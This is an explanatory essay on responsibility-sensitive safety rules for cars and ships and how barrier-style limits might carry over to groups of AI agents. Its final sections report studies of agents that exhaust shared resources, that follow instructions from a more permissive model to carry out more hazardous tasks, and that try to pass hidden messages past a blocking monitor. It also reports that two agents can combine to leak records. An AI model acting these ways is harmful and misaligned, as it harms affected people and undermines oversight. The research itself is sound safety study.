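A barrier certificate divides a measurable amount of avoidance, such as braking, between two robots. Traffic rules mostly assign responsibility for avoiding a collision by role. The driver behind must keep a safe distance from the car ahead, and a ship must keep out of the way of another crossing from its right. Drivers and captains can usually see which role they have, so they don't need to exchange numerical values. After a collision, the same rules help an investigator determine who failed to do their part.

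### Five rules for cars

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They worked at Mobileye, a company that develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems. Their starting point was the legal duty to take reasonable care. Courts decide case by case what is reasonable. RSS replaces that judgment with formulas, which build on five rules:

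1. Don't hit a car from behind.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Don't insist on your right of way if another driver fails to give it.
4. Be careful where you can't see well.
5. Avoid a crash whenever you can do so without causing another.

Under the third rule, for example, a car with a green light must still brake for a car stuck in the intersection if there is enough distance to stop.

RSS is designed to ensure that a car never causes a crash and that it makes up for reasonable mistakes by others. It does not guarantee that the car will never be in a crash, because a car surrounded by others in the middle lane of a busy highway can't stop them from hitting it.

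### The safe following distance

The first rule requires the rear car to keep a distance from which it can always stop in time. Let the rear car drive at speed v_r and the front car at v_f. In the worst case that RSS considers, the front car suddenly brakes at b_f, the hardest braking the rear car has to expect. The rear car accelerates at its maximum rate a during its response time ρ, then brakes at b_r, the least braking the rule requires.

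During the response time, the rear car travels v_r·ρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of v_r + aρ. Braking to a stop takes another (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_r). The front car stops after v_f²/(2b_f). The rear car must start at least as far back as the difference:

d_min = v_r·ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_r) − v_f²/(2b_f)

If the result is negative, the formula sets the distance to zero. Suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is 0.5 s, a is 2 m/s², b_r is 4 m/s² and b_f is 8 m/s². The rear car then travels 10.25 m before it brakes and 55.1 m while braking, and the front car stops after 25 m. The safe distance is 40.4 m, or about two seconds of driving at 20 m/s. The 1.8-second rule in the earlier cruise-control example would give 36 m.

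The derivation compares only the places where the cars stop. That is enough if the front car brakes harder, because once the rear car starts closing the gap, it keeps closing it until it stops. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) showed that the formula can fail when the rear car brakes harder. If b_r is 8 m/s² and b_f is 4 m/s² in the example, the formula gives a safe distance of zero. But the gap shrinks by 1.9 m before the two speeds match, so cars that started 1 m apart would collide while both were still moving. The paper added a separate calculation for this case.

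### The proper response

While the distance is safe, the rear car may drive as it likes within its acceleration limit. Once the distance becomes unsafe, the rear car must carry out a "proper response", which means reacting within the response time ρ and then braking at b_r or more until the distance is safe again or the car has stopped. The front car must not brake harder than b_f.

RSS also defines a safe sideways distance, and two cars are in danger only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways. The response depends on which distance became unsafe last. If two cars drive side by side and one drifts toward the other, the drifting car must stop its sideways motion, and the other only has to stay in its lane. Under the barrier rules, by contrast, a parked robot might have to back away from a robot driving at it.

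Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) comes closer to giving each vehicle a numerical share of the effort to avoid a collision. When two cars meet head-on in one lane, both must brake, but the car on the wrong side must brake harder than the car that belongs there.

The proof that these rules prevent collisions applies to each pair of cars separately. Two cars must reach an unsafe distance before they can collide. At the moment they reach it, they still have just enough room for the proper response, so they either regain a safe distance or stop without touching. The same argument applies the next time the distance becomes unsafe. If all road users comply and stay within the assumed limits, no collisions occur, a result Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call "utopia".

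Assigning the duty to one car also avoids the conflict in the earlier example, where the middle robot in a row had to accelerate left for one neighbor and right for the other. In a line of cars, the middle car must brake for the car ahead but doesn't have to speed up for the car behind. It can calculate the braking required for each car separately and apply the largest amount. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that this would fail if a front car also had to accelerate away from a fast car behind it.

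The price is a longer gap, because the rear car can't count on any help from the front car.

### Choosing the assumptions

The safe distance depends heavily on numbers that the rear car can't measure or can only estimate. The table changes one assumption at a time in the 20 m/s example:

| Assumption changed | Safe distance (m) |
|---|---|
| None | 40.4 |
| Response time 1.0 s instead of 0.5 s | 56.5 |
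| No acceleration during the response time | 35.0 |
| Rear car brakes at 3 m/s² instead of 4 | 58.8 |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² instead of 4 | 22.0 |
| Front car brakes at up to 6 m/s² instead of 8 | 32.0 |
| Front car brakes at up to 10 m/s² instead of 8 | 45.4 |
| Front car can stop instantly | 65.4 |

These choices also determine how much traffic a road can carry. If cars are 5 m long and keep exactly the safe distance, a lane carries about 1,590 cars an hour with the original values. It carries 2,670 if the rear cars can reliably brake at 6 m/s², and 1,130 if they can reliably brake at only 3 m/s². Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set the values, because the values determine what drivers may expect of each other.

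The engineering association IEEE published its standard 2846 in April 2022. It lists assumptions that a self-driving system's safety model must make about other road users, such as how hard the car in front may brake. These assumptions must cover "reasonably foreseeable" behavior, which IEEE (2022) defines as technically possible behavior with "a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". The standard's overview gives the limits as symbols without numbers, and the verification methods set no pass/fail criteria, so two manufacturers could make all the listed assumptions and still keep different distances from other road users.

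The same overview found only two such numbers in existing regulations. A United Nations rule for automated lane keeping treats braking above 5 m/s² as an emergency maneuver. A German rule lets a self-driving car assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s², which would make the distance in the example 45.4 m. Research doesn't settle the values either, since the maximum pedestrian speeds that IEEE collected range from 1.8 m/s for walking to 12.4 m/s (45 km/h) for someone running across an intersection.

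A companion guide, IEEE (2024), describes ways to identify and validate values for a given situation. According to IEEE's working-group page, standard 2846 does not cover errors in perception or prediction and does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. Jack Weast of Intel, who co-wrote the 2019 critique, said in Fierce Electronics' *New safety standard governs self-driving cars* that the standard's developers had to give up the idea of perfect safety because it would have limited self-driving cars to 5 miles per hour or less, or kept them off the road.

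### Extensions, critiques and current use

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) describes RSS as a set of contracts. Each car may assume that the others behave responsibly and must behave responsibly itself. Each rule pairs a condition that the car can check now with a proper response that keeps it safe from then on. A car could use such rules to supervise a complicated driving program, much as a safety filter supervises a nominal controller. The program drives while the condition holds, and a simpler controller carries out the proper response when the condition is about to fail.

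Each rule needs its own proof for each kind of situation, and Hasuo notes that the number of situations is huge. The existing proofs were also written by hand, so they could contain mistakes. In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Strauss and Mitsch (2023) used the theorem prover KeYmaera X to check the rules for cars in the same lane. They then derived specific controllers from the verified rules and translated them into Python in a way that preserved the proof. Monitors compare the cars' behavior with the model, because the proof doesn't cover a car that moves in ways the model doesn't allow.

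*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) restates RSS in a logic of obligations and permissions, in which a car must not drive aggressively but may drive assertively. This version doesn't depend on the equations of motion. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies RSS to driving software that runs outside the vehicle, where any network delay adds to the response time. In the 20 m/s example, an extra 0.1 s of delay would lengthen the safe distance by 3.2 m.

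Road conditions are a harder problem. Brakes can overheat, tires wear down, and a slope reduces the braking a car can achieve. Two cars on the same road may also have different grip, such as when the leader brakes on a cleared track while the follower's tires are on ice. Koopman and colleagues calculated that a car at 25 m/s would need a gap of more than half a kilometer in that case. No one would accept such a gap on a dry summer day, so it is impractical to assume the worst case in all conditions.

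They propose dividing the conditions into many small categories, such as flat dry road or icy hill, and calculating a safe distance for each. A car might switch to an icy category before a bridge in near-freezing weather, even if it has detected no ice. The proof holds within each category without using probabilities, but it remains uncertain whether the car has chosen the right category. A car that misjudges the road will keep the wrong distance.

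Mobileye's *MaaS and robotaxis at scale* (June 2026) still lists RSS as one of two safety frameworks behind the company's self-driving system, Mobileye Drive. The other is a method for combining and checking the system's decisions. Mobileye also states that a car following RSS will never cause an accident through its driving decisions. This claim uses RSS's own definition of "cause", and the car could still be in an accident. Mobileye treats perception errors separately and aims to make them rare.

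### Give-way and stand-on vessels

Ships have followed role-based rules for much longer than self-driving cars. The current International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea, or COLREGs, date from 1972. When two powered vessels in sight of each other risk a collision, the rules distinguish three encounters:

- Overtaking: the vessel coming up from behind keeps out of the way.
- Head-on: both vessels turn right, so that they pass left side to left side.
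- Crossing: the vessel that has the other on its right keeps out of the way and, if possible, avoids crossing ahead of it.

The head-on rule sets in advance which side to pass on, which prevents the "reciprocal dance" in which two robots keep choosing the same side. In crossing and overtaking encounters, one vessel is the give-way vessel, which must act early and substantially, and the other is the stand-on vessel. Other rules assign these roles by vessel type, so a powered vessel normally gives way to one that is fishing or under sail. When vessels can't see each other in fog, neither is the stand-on vessel.

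Under Rule 17, the stand-on vessel must at first keep its course and speed so that the give-way vessel can predict where it will be. It may take its own action to avoid a collision as soon as it becomes apparent that the give-way vessel is not taking appropriate action. If the vessels get so close that the give-way vessel can no longer prevent a collision alone, the stand-on vessel must do whatever will best help to avoid one. The give-way vessel remains obliged to keep out of the way throughout.

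A small change in the direction of approach can reverse the roles. A vessel counts as overtaking if it approaches from more than 22.5° behind the other's beam, the direction straight out to the side. Suppose ship A approaches ship B from the right, close to this limit. If A is just ahead of the limit, the ships are crossing and B must give way, but if A is just behind it, A is overtaking and must give way. A measurement error of one degree may lead each ship to expect the other to give way. The rules require a vessel in doubt to assume that it is overtaking, but a computer with a slightly wrong measurement may not flag the case as doubtful.

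### Good seamanship and three-ship encounters

Much of the COLREGs is harder to turn into a program than the 22.5° limit. The rules require action in "ample time" and with regard to "good seamanship". How much time is ample depends on the ships' size, the visibility, the depth of the water and the traffic nearby. The rules also allow a vessel to depart from them when necessary to avoid immediate danger.

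A programmer could replace these phrases with numbers, as RSS does for reasonable care. For example, the program could require a turn of at least 30° when the other vessel is 3 km away. That might work well on the open sea, but in a narrow channel such a turn could run the ship aground, and a good captain would slow down instead. *Towards A COLREGs Compliant Autonomous Surface Vessel in a Constrained Channel* (2022) deals with navigation in such channels. Adding more numbers could cover more cases, but the phrases also apply to situations nobody listed in advance.

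The usual safety filter has difficulty following the COLREGs because it changes the nominal command as little as possible. Suppose two ships are meeting head-on, and one has ten minutes to move its track 200 m to the side. At 10 m/s, a turn of 2° is enough. This satisfies the distance constraint, but the other ship's crew may not notice the turn or know what the first ship intends. The COLREGs require a change large enough for the other crew to see readily, and advise against a series of small ones.

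The rules also assign roles to pairs of ships, and these roles can conflict when three ships meet. If three powered ships approach the same point from directions 120° apart, each must give way to the ship on its right and hold its course for the ship on its left, and it cannot do both. If all three turn right, they circle the meeting point like cars in a roundabout and pass safely, but each departs from its duty to hold course. Wang and colleagues resolve deadlocks among robots in the same way. For ships, this solution relies on seamanship and the permission to depart from the rules.

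### Controllers for autonomous vessels

The shape of a barrier's forbidden area can encode part of a vessel's role. Suppose the give-way vessel must stay out of a disc of radius 500 m, centered 300 m ahead of the stand-on vessel. The disc extends 800 m in front of the stand-on vessel but only 200 m behind it. Passing behind therefore usually takes a smaller change of course, so a filter that minimizes the change will usually steer the give-way vessel that way, as the crossing rule requires.

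A forbidden area alone cannot enforce Rule 17. Rule 17 requires a stand-on vessel to hold its course, but a distance barrier lets the vessel change course freely while there is plenty of room. A separate program has to decide which of the rule's three stages applies and change the constraints accordingly. *Distributed Control Barrier Functions for Safe Multi-Vehicle Navigation in Heterogeneous USV Fleets* (2026) applies distributed barriers to fleets of different uncrewed vessels.

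*A COLREGs-Compliant Conflict Resolution Strategy for Autonomous Surface Vehicles* (2023) uses another method, which resolves conflicts between two vessels and handles larger groups one pair at a time. Its tests included autonomous vessels on a lake. Handling pairs in turn keeps the calculation simple, but in the three-ship example it would still need a rule for which duty comes first.

*Hybrid Collision Avoidance for ASVs Compliant with COLREGs Rules 8 and 13–17* (Eriksen, Bitar and colleagues, 2019) describes a controller with three layers. One plans an energy-saving route, another adjusts it for moving vessels and the COLREGs, and the last handles emergencies. The controller avoided collisions in all three simulated scenarios, which included several rules applying at once and vessels that ignored the rules. However, three scenarios are too few to estimate a failure rate.

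Regulation of autonomous ships is at an early stage. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted its first safety code for them in May 2026. The code is voluntary and applies to cargo ships (IMO, *New international framework will regulate ships*, 2026). It took effect on July 1 (U.S. Coast Guard, *Adoption of the International Code*, 2026). It also covers autonomous and remotely operated ships with crew on board (NUS Centre for International Law, *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*).

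The code sets goals for areas such as navigation, communication links and remote operation. Each ship must still have a master, who may be on shore and has overall responsibility. Ships under the code must also comply with IMO's mandatory rules, so a computer that steers a ship has to follow the same COLREGs as a human crew. IMO scheduled work on a trial phase for December 2026. It expects to adopt a mandatory code by July 2030, and that code would take effect in 2032.

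### Fault and prevention

If collisions cannot happen when everyone follows the rules, then any collision means that someone broke a rule or exceeded an assumed limit. Hasuo suggests using RSS to determine liability on this basis, though a rule can be useful for assigning fault even when it fails to prevent a crash.

Suppose a car follows another at the safe distance of 40.4 m, and the leader brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8. The leader stops after 20 m. In the worst case, the follower needs 65.4 m to stop but has only 60.4 m, so it hits the leader at 6.3 m/s. Under RSS, the leader is at fault because it braked too hard. The fifth rule can still prevent this crash, since it requires the follower to brake at 8 m/s² if it can, and the follower then stops after 37.8 m. This backup duty relies on the follower having braking power in reserve, which it might not have on a wet road.

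In other cases, the rules permit the behavior that leads to the crash. A car with a green light is allowed to assume that a pedestrian waiting at a crossing will stay on the sidewalk. If the pedestrian steps out when the car is too close to stop, the car is not responsible under RSS. Slowing down at every such crossing would prevent more of these collisions but would delay traffic. The rule therefore sets an acceptable level of risk as well as assigning blame.

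Sometimes the rules don't assign blame to any of the vehicles that collide. Suppose the leader swerves around a stationary car at the last moment, and the follower hits the stationary car. The follower was allowed to assume that the leader was keeping a safe distance from whatever was ahead of it. The leader broke the rules but was not in the collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that nobody is clearly responsible here.

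Fault under RSS may also differ from the ordinary idea of blame. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) argues that a car may help others by departing from the proper response. For example, a driver who brakes harder than the assumed limit to avoid hitting a child would be at fault if the car behind then hit the driver's car. The paper instead proposes a measure of causal responsibility, which takes too much computation for real-time driving.

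At sea, Rule 17 requires the stand-on vessel to act once the give-way vessel can no longer avoid a collision by itself. Whether this duty begins early enough depends on the ships. Suppose a ferry can avoid a collision by itself until 60 seconds beforehand, while a loaded tanker needs 240 seconds. If the tanker should give way but doesn't, the ferry must act from 240 seconds before the collision, which leaves it 180 seconds to start its maneuver. If the ferry should give way but doesn't, the tanker's duty begins only 60 seconds before the collision, 180 seconds too late for it to avoid the ferry alone. The tanker therefore has to act earlier, when Rule 17 permits but does not require it to and the ferry could still turn away.

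## What carries over to interacting AI agents

AI agents are programs that use large language models to carry out tasks, such as running code, placing orders or sending messages. Companies often run them in groups, and the robot results suggest a way to keep such groups safe. The argument by analogy has three premises:

- Many AI agents act in a shared environment, as robots share a floor.
- A designer can give each agent limits on its own actions.
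- Local limits can secure a property of the whole group, as they do for robots.

The third premise needs the most care, because the team theorem for robots has premises of its own. Someone must be able to measure the shared state, and everyone must agree on which states are unsafe. Actions must have bounds, their effects must be predictable, and the agents must comply. The table checks these premises for robots, for a shared quota and for attempts to persuade people:

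| Premise | Robots | Shared quota | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable state | Positions and velocities | Units left | People's beliefs, which no sensor can read |
| Agreed unsafe region | Closer than the minimum distance | Below zero units | Disputed, since honest arguments persuade too |
| Bounded actions | Acceleration limits | Units per request | Message length, but not its effect |
| Known dynamics | Equations of motion | Subtraction | Reactions vary from person to person |
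| Compliance | Every robot runs its filter | The server can refuse requests | No clear limit to comply with |

### Five agents and one quota

Suppose five software agents share a quota of database queries with 1,000 units left. If h is the number of units left, the barrier condition with κ(h) = 0.1h limits their total use to 10% of h per minute. At first, the agents may use 100 units a minute, or 20 each. When 500 units are left, each may use 10 a minute. If all five always use their full allowance, 368 units remain after ten minutes, and the quota never quite runs out.

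Suppose that, with 1,000 units left, one agent ignores the limit and takes 200 units a minute, twice what all five may use together. The other four can only stop, because they cannot put units back. The quota then lasts 5 minutes, compared with 4.2 minutes if they keep using their shrinking allowances. A robot may also be able to retreat. Agents could do something similar with a resource they can return, such as computer memory. Each of the four would have to give back 25 units a minute to hold the group's net use at 100 units a minute.

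A quota also links all the agents at once instead of in pairs, so each agent's limit depends on the size of the group. If a sixth agent joins and all six use 20 units a minute, the total is 120, even though none has exceeded its own limit.

### Enforcing limits outside the agents

The server that hands out the units can solve both problems by refusing requests that would take the total above the joint limit. Like the Robotarium's common filter over untrusted code, it works even if the agents don't comply, and it doesn't have to infer from an agent's past behavior whether to trust that agent.

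*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) applies this idea to permissions. An agent's extra permissions draw down a budget that refills at a fixed rate. When the budget reaches zero, the issuer revokes all the extra permissions, so the budget never becomes negative. Sub-agents share their parent's budget, so an agent gets no extra budget by creating more of them.

*Token Budgets* (2026) catalogs 63 incidents in which language-model agents overran their budgets. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulates how a group of agents can exceed a shared limit even when each agent obeys its own. Fifty purchasing agents work for one company, which accepts a possible loss of $250,000 a day. Each agent may place orders of up to $50,000, subject to a rate limit. A price alert then prompts many of them to buy at once. Every order met the local limits, but the total loss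 exceeded the company's limit in all 300 runs, averaging 2.4 times that limit. With 1,000 agents and the same company limit, the average was 48 times the limit.

These local caps were too loose to enforce the joint limit. On average, a quarter of an order's value is unrecoverable, so fifty orders of $50,000 would lose the company $625,000. An equal split of the joint limit would give each agent $5,000. But the median order is $15,000, and a cautious estimate of the loss on it is $7,800, so the split would block most orders, even on days when few other agents were buying.

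Mohammadi instead uses a shared ledger, which reserves the estimated loss before an order goes through and blocks the order if the total would exceed the limit. No run with the ledger exceeded the limit, but the ledger admitted only 14% of the orders prompted by the alert. The ledger guarantees only that the total estimated loss stays within the limit, so the actual loss can still exceed it if the estimates are too low or one event causes many losses together.

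Barrier certificates carry over even more directly to physical robots run by AI models, where a language model can serve as the nominal controller. The survey *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) describes barrier filters that adjust the controller's commands before the robot acts. The robot's dynamics still have to match the filter's model closely enough.

In *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis* (2025), GPT-4o steered a small wheeled robot, and a filter checked its commands by predicting where the robot could go over several time steps. The robot had no collisions in the reported tests. GPT-4o could issue at most 1.5 commands a second, so a robot moving at 0.5 m/s would travel at least 33 cm between commands. A filter that checked only the present moment would have missed what happened during that gap.

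### Risks among many agents

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways groups of agents can fail. Agents may fail to cooperate when they share a goal (miscoordination) or when their goals differ (conflict), or they may cooperate where they should compete, for example by keeping prices high (collusion). The paper also names seven risk factors: unequal information, network effects, selection pressures, unstable dynamics, lack of trust, goals or abilities that emerge only in the group, and security weaknesses.

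Barrier certificates mainly address miscoordination, because robots with different tasks usually still share an interest in not colliding. Hammond and colleagues point out that aligning each agent with its own user doesn't prevent conflict if the users' interests diverge. Limiting each agent's actions can still help, but someone has to decide whose interests the limits should protect.

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, are more optimistic about controlling agents from outside. They argue that artificial general intelligence, the ability to do any task people routinely do, may first appear in a network of more limited agents. They propose that such agents trade in a controlled market with verified identities, fees for harm to others, and human oversight. For example, an agent that filled a shared database with redundant text would pay a higher fee. They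 think a group may be easier to govern than a single powerful system because the interactions between its agents are visible, while a model's internal reasoning is opaque.

Their proposals also include rate limits, resource quotas and circuit breakers, which slow or halt activity when a risk indicator passes a threshold. A breaker set at the limit acts only there, like Nagumo's condition, whereas a barrier condition would restrict the agents earlier. In Mohammadi's simulation, losses reached 1.03 times the limit even when the breaker reacted to them instantly. When it reacted after 50 time steps, the length of the burst of orders, losses reached 2.2 times the limit.

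### Agents that exhaust a shared resource

Several experiments from 2026 tested agents with a measurable shared resource but no enforced individual limits. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) gave four copies of a model a shared energy reserve. Each agent managed electricity for one user and was told to keep that user supplied. After using its own supply, each agent needed 2.75 kWh per round from the reserve, so the four together needed 11 kWh per round. The reserve renewed itself fastest when it was half full. The agents couldn't communicate, and their instructions didn't ask them to preserve the reserve.

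The agents sustained the reserve when it could renew up to 13.75 kWh per round, but effectively emptied it in 29 of 30 runs when it could renew at most 9.17 kWh. Those 30 runs lasted 24 rounds each, with ten runs for each of Grok-4.3, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-flash-lite. More reasoning effort greatly reduced the depletion for Gemini but not for the other two models.

The researchers calculated that even agents that cared only about their own supply could have sustained the reserve if they had given enough weight to later rounds. An enforced limit could also have sustained it. Ignoring wear on the reserve, a limit of 2.29 kWh per agent would have kept it half full, and each agent would have had to save 0.46 kWh per round or buy it from the grid.

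In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), five agents shared a server with 20 units of computing power. Each could request 2 to 8 units per round. If the requests added up to more than 20, the server multiplied each one by (20/total)². The agents overloaded the server under all three versions of their instructions, including one that made avoiding overload the top priority.

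The server's rule gives an advantage to agents that request more than their fair share. If four agents ask for a fair share of 4 units and the fifth asks for 8, the fifth gets 5.6 and the others get 2.8 each. A fixed cap of 4 units per agent would have prevented the overload and removed the advantage of asking for more. Huang and colleagues likewise suggest that such systems may need hard constraints, since prompts alone did not solve the problem.

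Agents may also refuse to adopt the limits they need. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents shared a fishery and could write rules as short programs and vote on them. They drafted rules that would have saved the group, including some that removed members, but voted these rules down.

Groups of AI agents can also use too little of a resource, as Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) report in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*. A barrier condition would not correct this, because it only limits use and never requires it.

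### Teams that neglect safety

In other experiments, the harm came from what a team produced together. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on ten consulting tasks and two software tasks. The teams generally achieved more of the business goals but followed the developer's ethical guidelines less closely. With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams on an ethics scale from 1 to 7. The difference was still 2.27 points after excluding cases where an agent refused the task.

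Refusals had little effect within a team. When one agent declined to take part, the others stopped emailing it and finished the proposal without it. A robot helps avoid a collision even by stopping, but an agent that refuses may only remove itself from the task.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the cause of this gap. In one task, agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000, and discharging one cost $500.

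Like an infeasible QP, the task had no solution that met both requirements. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treating 27 of them would bring the average cost to $1,445, but the budget covered only 14 patients. The agents therefore had to choose which requirement to relax. The researchers used the single agent's choice as their standard, so the experiment measured how far a team departed from that choice.

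Each team had one project manager and eight programmers, all running the same model. Teams caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than single agents did, by 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview and 36 with Claude Opus 4.7. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, the gap for Mythos Preview was only 3 points. So a model's results on one task didn't predict how a team would do on another.

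In the sepsis task, the programmers tended to work only on their own parts. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the whole program, notice the harm and try to fix it. These three behaviors statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. The link was weaker in the news task.

A barrier certificate assigns each robot a share of the duty to avoid collisions, but no agent in these teams was clearly responsible for the safety of the whole program. Although two robots stay safe when each takes the whole duty, telling every agent to take full responsibility didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was a written safety specification plus one agent with authority to fix any part of the program. All the tests used Claude models, so other models may respond differently.

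An agent's role can also affect whether it carries out a hazardous task. *Delegated Misalignment* (2026) reports that GPT-5 fully carried out 22.5% of hazardous tasks when working alone and 61.2% of the same tasks when taking orders from a more permissive model.

### Harms without an agreed barrier function

The post *Can we align AI by governing the numbers it pushes*, by a developer of multi-agent systems, observes that agents' actions reach real-world systems as numbers and explores whether mathematical bounds on those numbers could give firm guarantees. Such bounds work when the size of an action determines the harm, as with overspending, but a spending limit doesn't prevent a payment within the limit from going to a fraudster.

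Measuring deception would require comparing what an agent says with the information it has and with what the listener comes to believe, and there is no reliable way to do this. Persuasion is also hard to measure, because the same message may inform one person and mislead another.

Collusion is hard to define by its results, since a high price may reflect collusion or high costs. Tomašev and colleagues note that pricing algorithms can learn to coordinate just by observing the market, so blocking messages between them isn't enough to prevent collusion. Hidden messages are another possible route. Huang and colleagues tested whether one agent could pass a secret number to another while a third blocked any message containing numbers. The attempt failed in all ten runs, but the test used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

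Some researchers have applied barrier functions directly to language models. Miyaoka and Inoue (2025), in *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models*, compare unwanted text to an obstacle in a vehicle's path. Their h comes from a program that scores text as positive, neutral or negative:

h = positive score − the higher of the other two scores

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The filter allows a token only if the new h is at least γ times the old h, where γ is between 0 and 1. For example, scores of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 give h = 0.5, so with γ = 0.8 the next token must keep h at 0.4 or above.

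The guarantee covers only the score, which may be wrong. Miyaoka and Inoue acknowledge that it is hard to build a function that perfectly separates desirable from undesirable text. Their scoring program was also designed for whole texts, but the filter applies it to unfinished ones, so the filter may block a sentence that starts with criticism and ends with praise. A version that looks several tokens ahead reduces this problem.

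*Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue* proves that, in its model of text generation, almost any function can serve as a control barrier function if the filter controls the first token. The mathematical condition therefore gives little help in choosing the right function h. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) makes the similar point that nobody can list every danger in advance, using the example of an assistant that should tell a user to choose a microwave-safe bowl.

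Examples for training learned barriers are easier to label for robots, because a simulator can check whether two robots collided. Researchers can do the same for some language-model agents. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) tested safety filters in simulated driving and online commerce, where the outcomes to avoid included collisions and bankruptcy. For deception or manipulation, people would first have to agree on which examples to label unsafe. The paper's filters also protect against the actions of only one model at a time and don't divide a joint constraint among several agents.

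### Safe agents in unsafe combinations

A more general objection is that combining safe components can produce an unsafe system. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents, neither of which can reach a forbidden goal alone, may be able to reach it together. For example, two agents could leak medical records if one can read the records but not send them, and the other can email outsiders but has no access to the records.

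*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) argues that a list of individually approved agents cannot determine which pairs are safe. Suppose each agent holds half of a dangerous program, and only matching halves work. Every agent is safe with a partner whose half doesn't match, so to allow every safe pair, the list must include every agent, which means it also allows the matching pairs.

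These results don't contradict the team theorem for robots, because the robots' local constraints come from dividing a joint one. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the general requirement that local obligations certify safety only if together they imply the shared safety goal. When they do, each agent may rely on the others to meet their obligations. Testing every agent separately is a common shortcut, but the proofs rule it out because such tests don't show that the obligations together imply the shared goal.

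They also point to a harder kind of constraint, which can't be divided into shares the way a limit on a sum can. One example is the rule that the two office agents must not combine their abilities. To enforce it, either one agent has to lose its ability completely, or someone has to check what information has passed between the agents before each email.

The order of actions can matter too. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that changing only the order in which agents took turns greatly affected the outcome. Two robots' accelerations add up to the same total in either order, but a local rule for agents that respond to each other's messages would have to work for every order the system allows.

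Even a valid set of limits protects only what its model describes. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) gives the example of a payment recorded as within budget, although the service may have charged extra fees. The Robotarium's robots had a physical version of this problem when their wheels slipped.

A monitor that can read every agent's information could catch some dangerous combinations. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* notes that such a monitor would let designers treat the group much like a single agent. But the agents may belong to different companies, which have their own safety systems and may not want to give a shared monitor access to their data.
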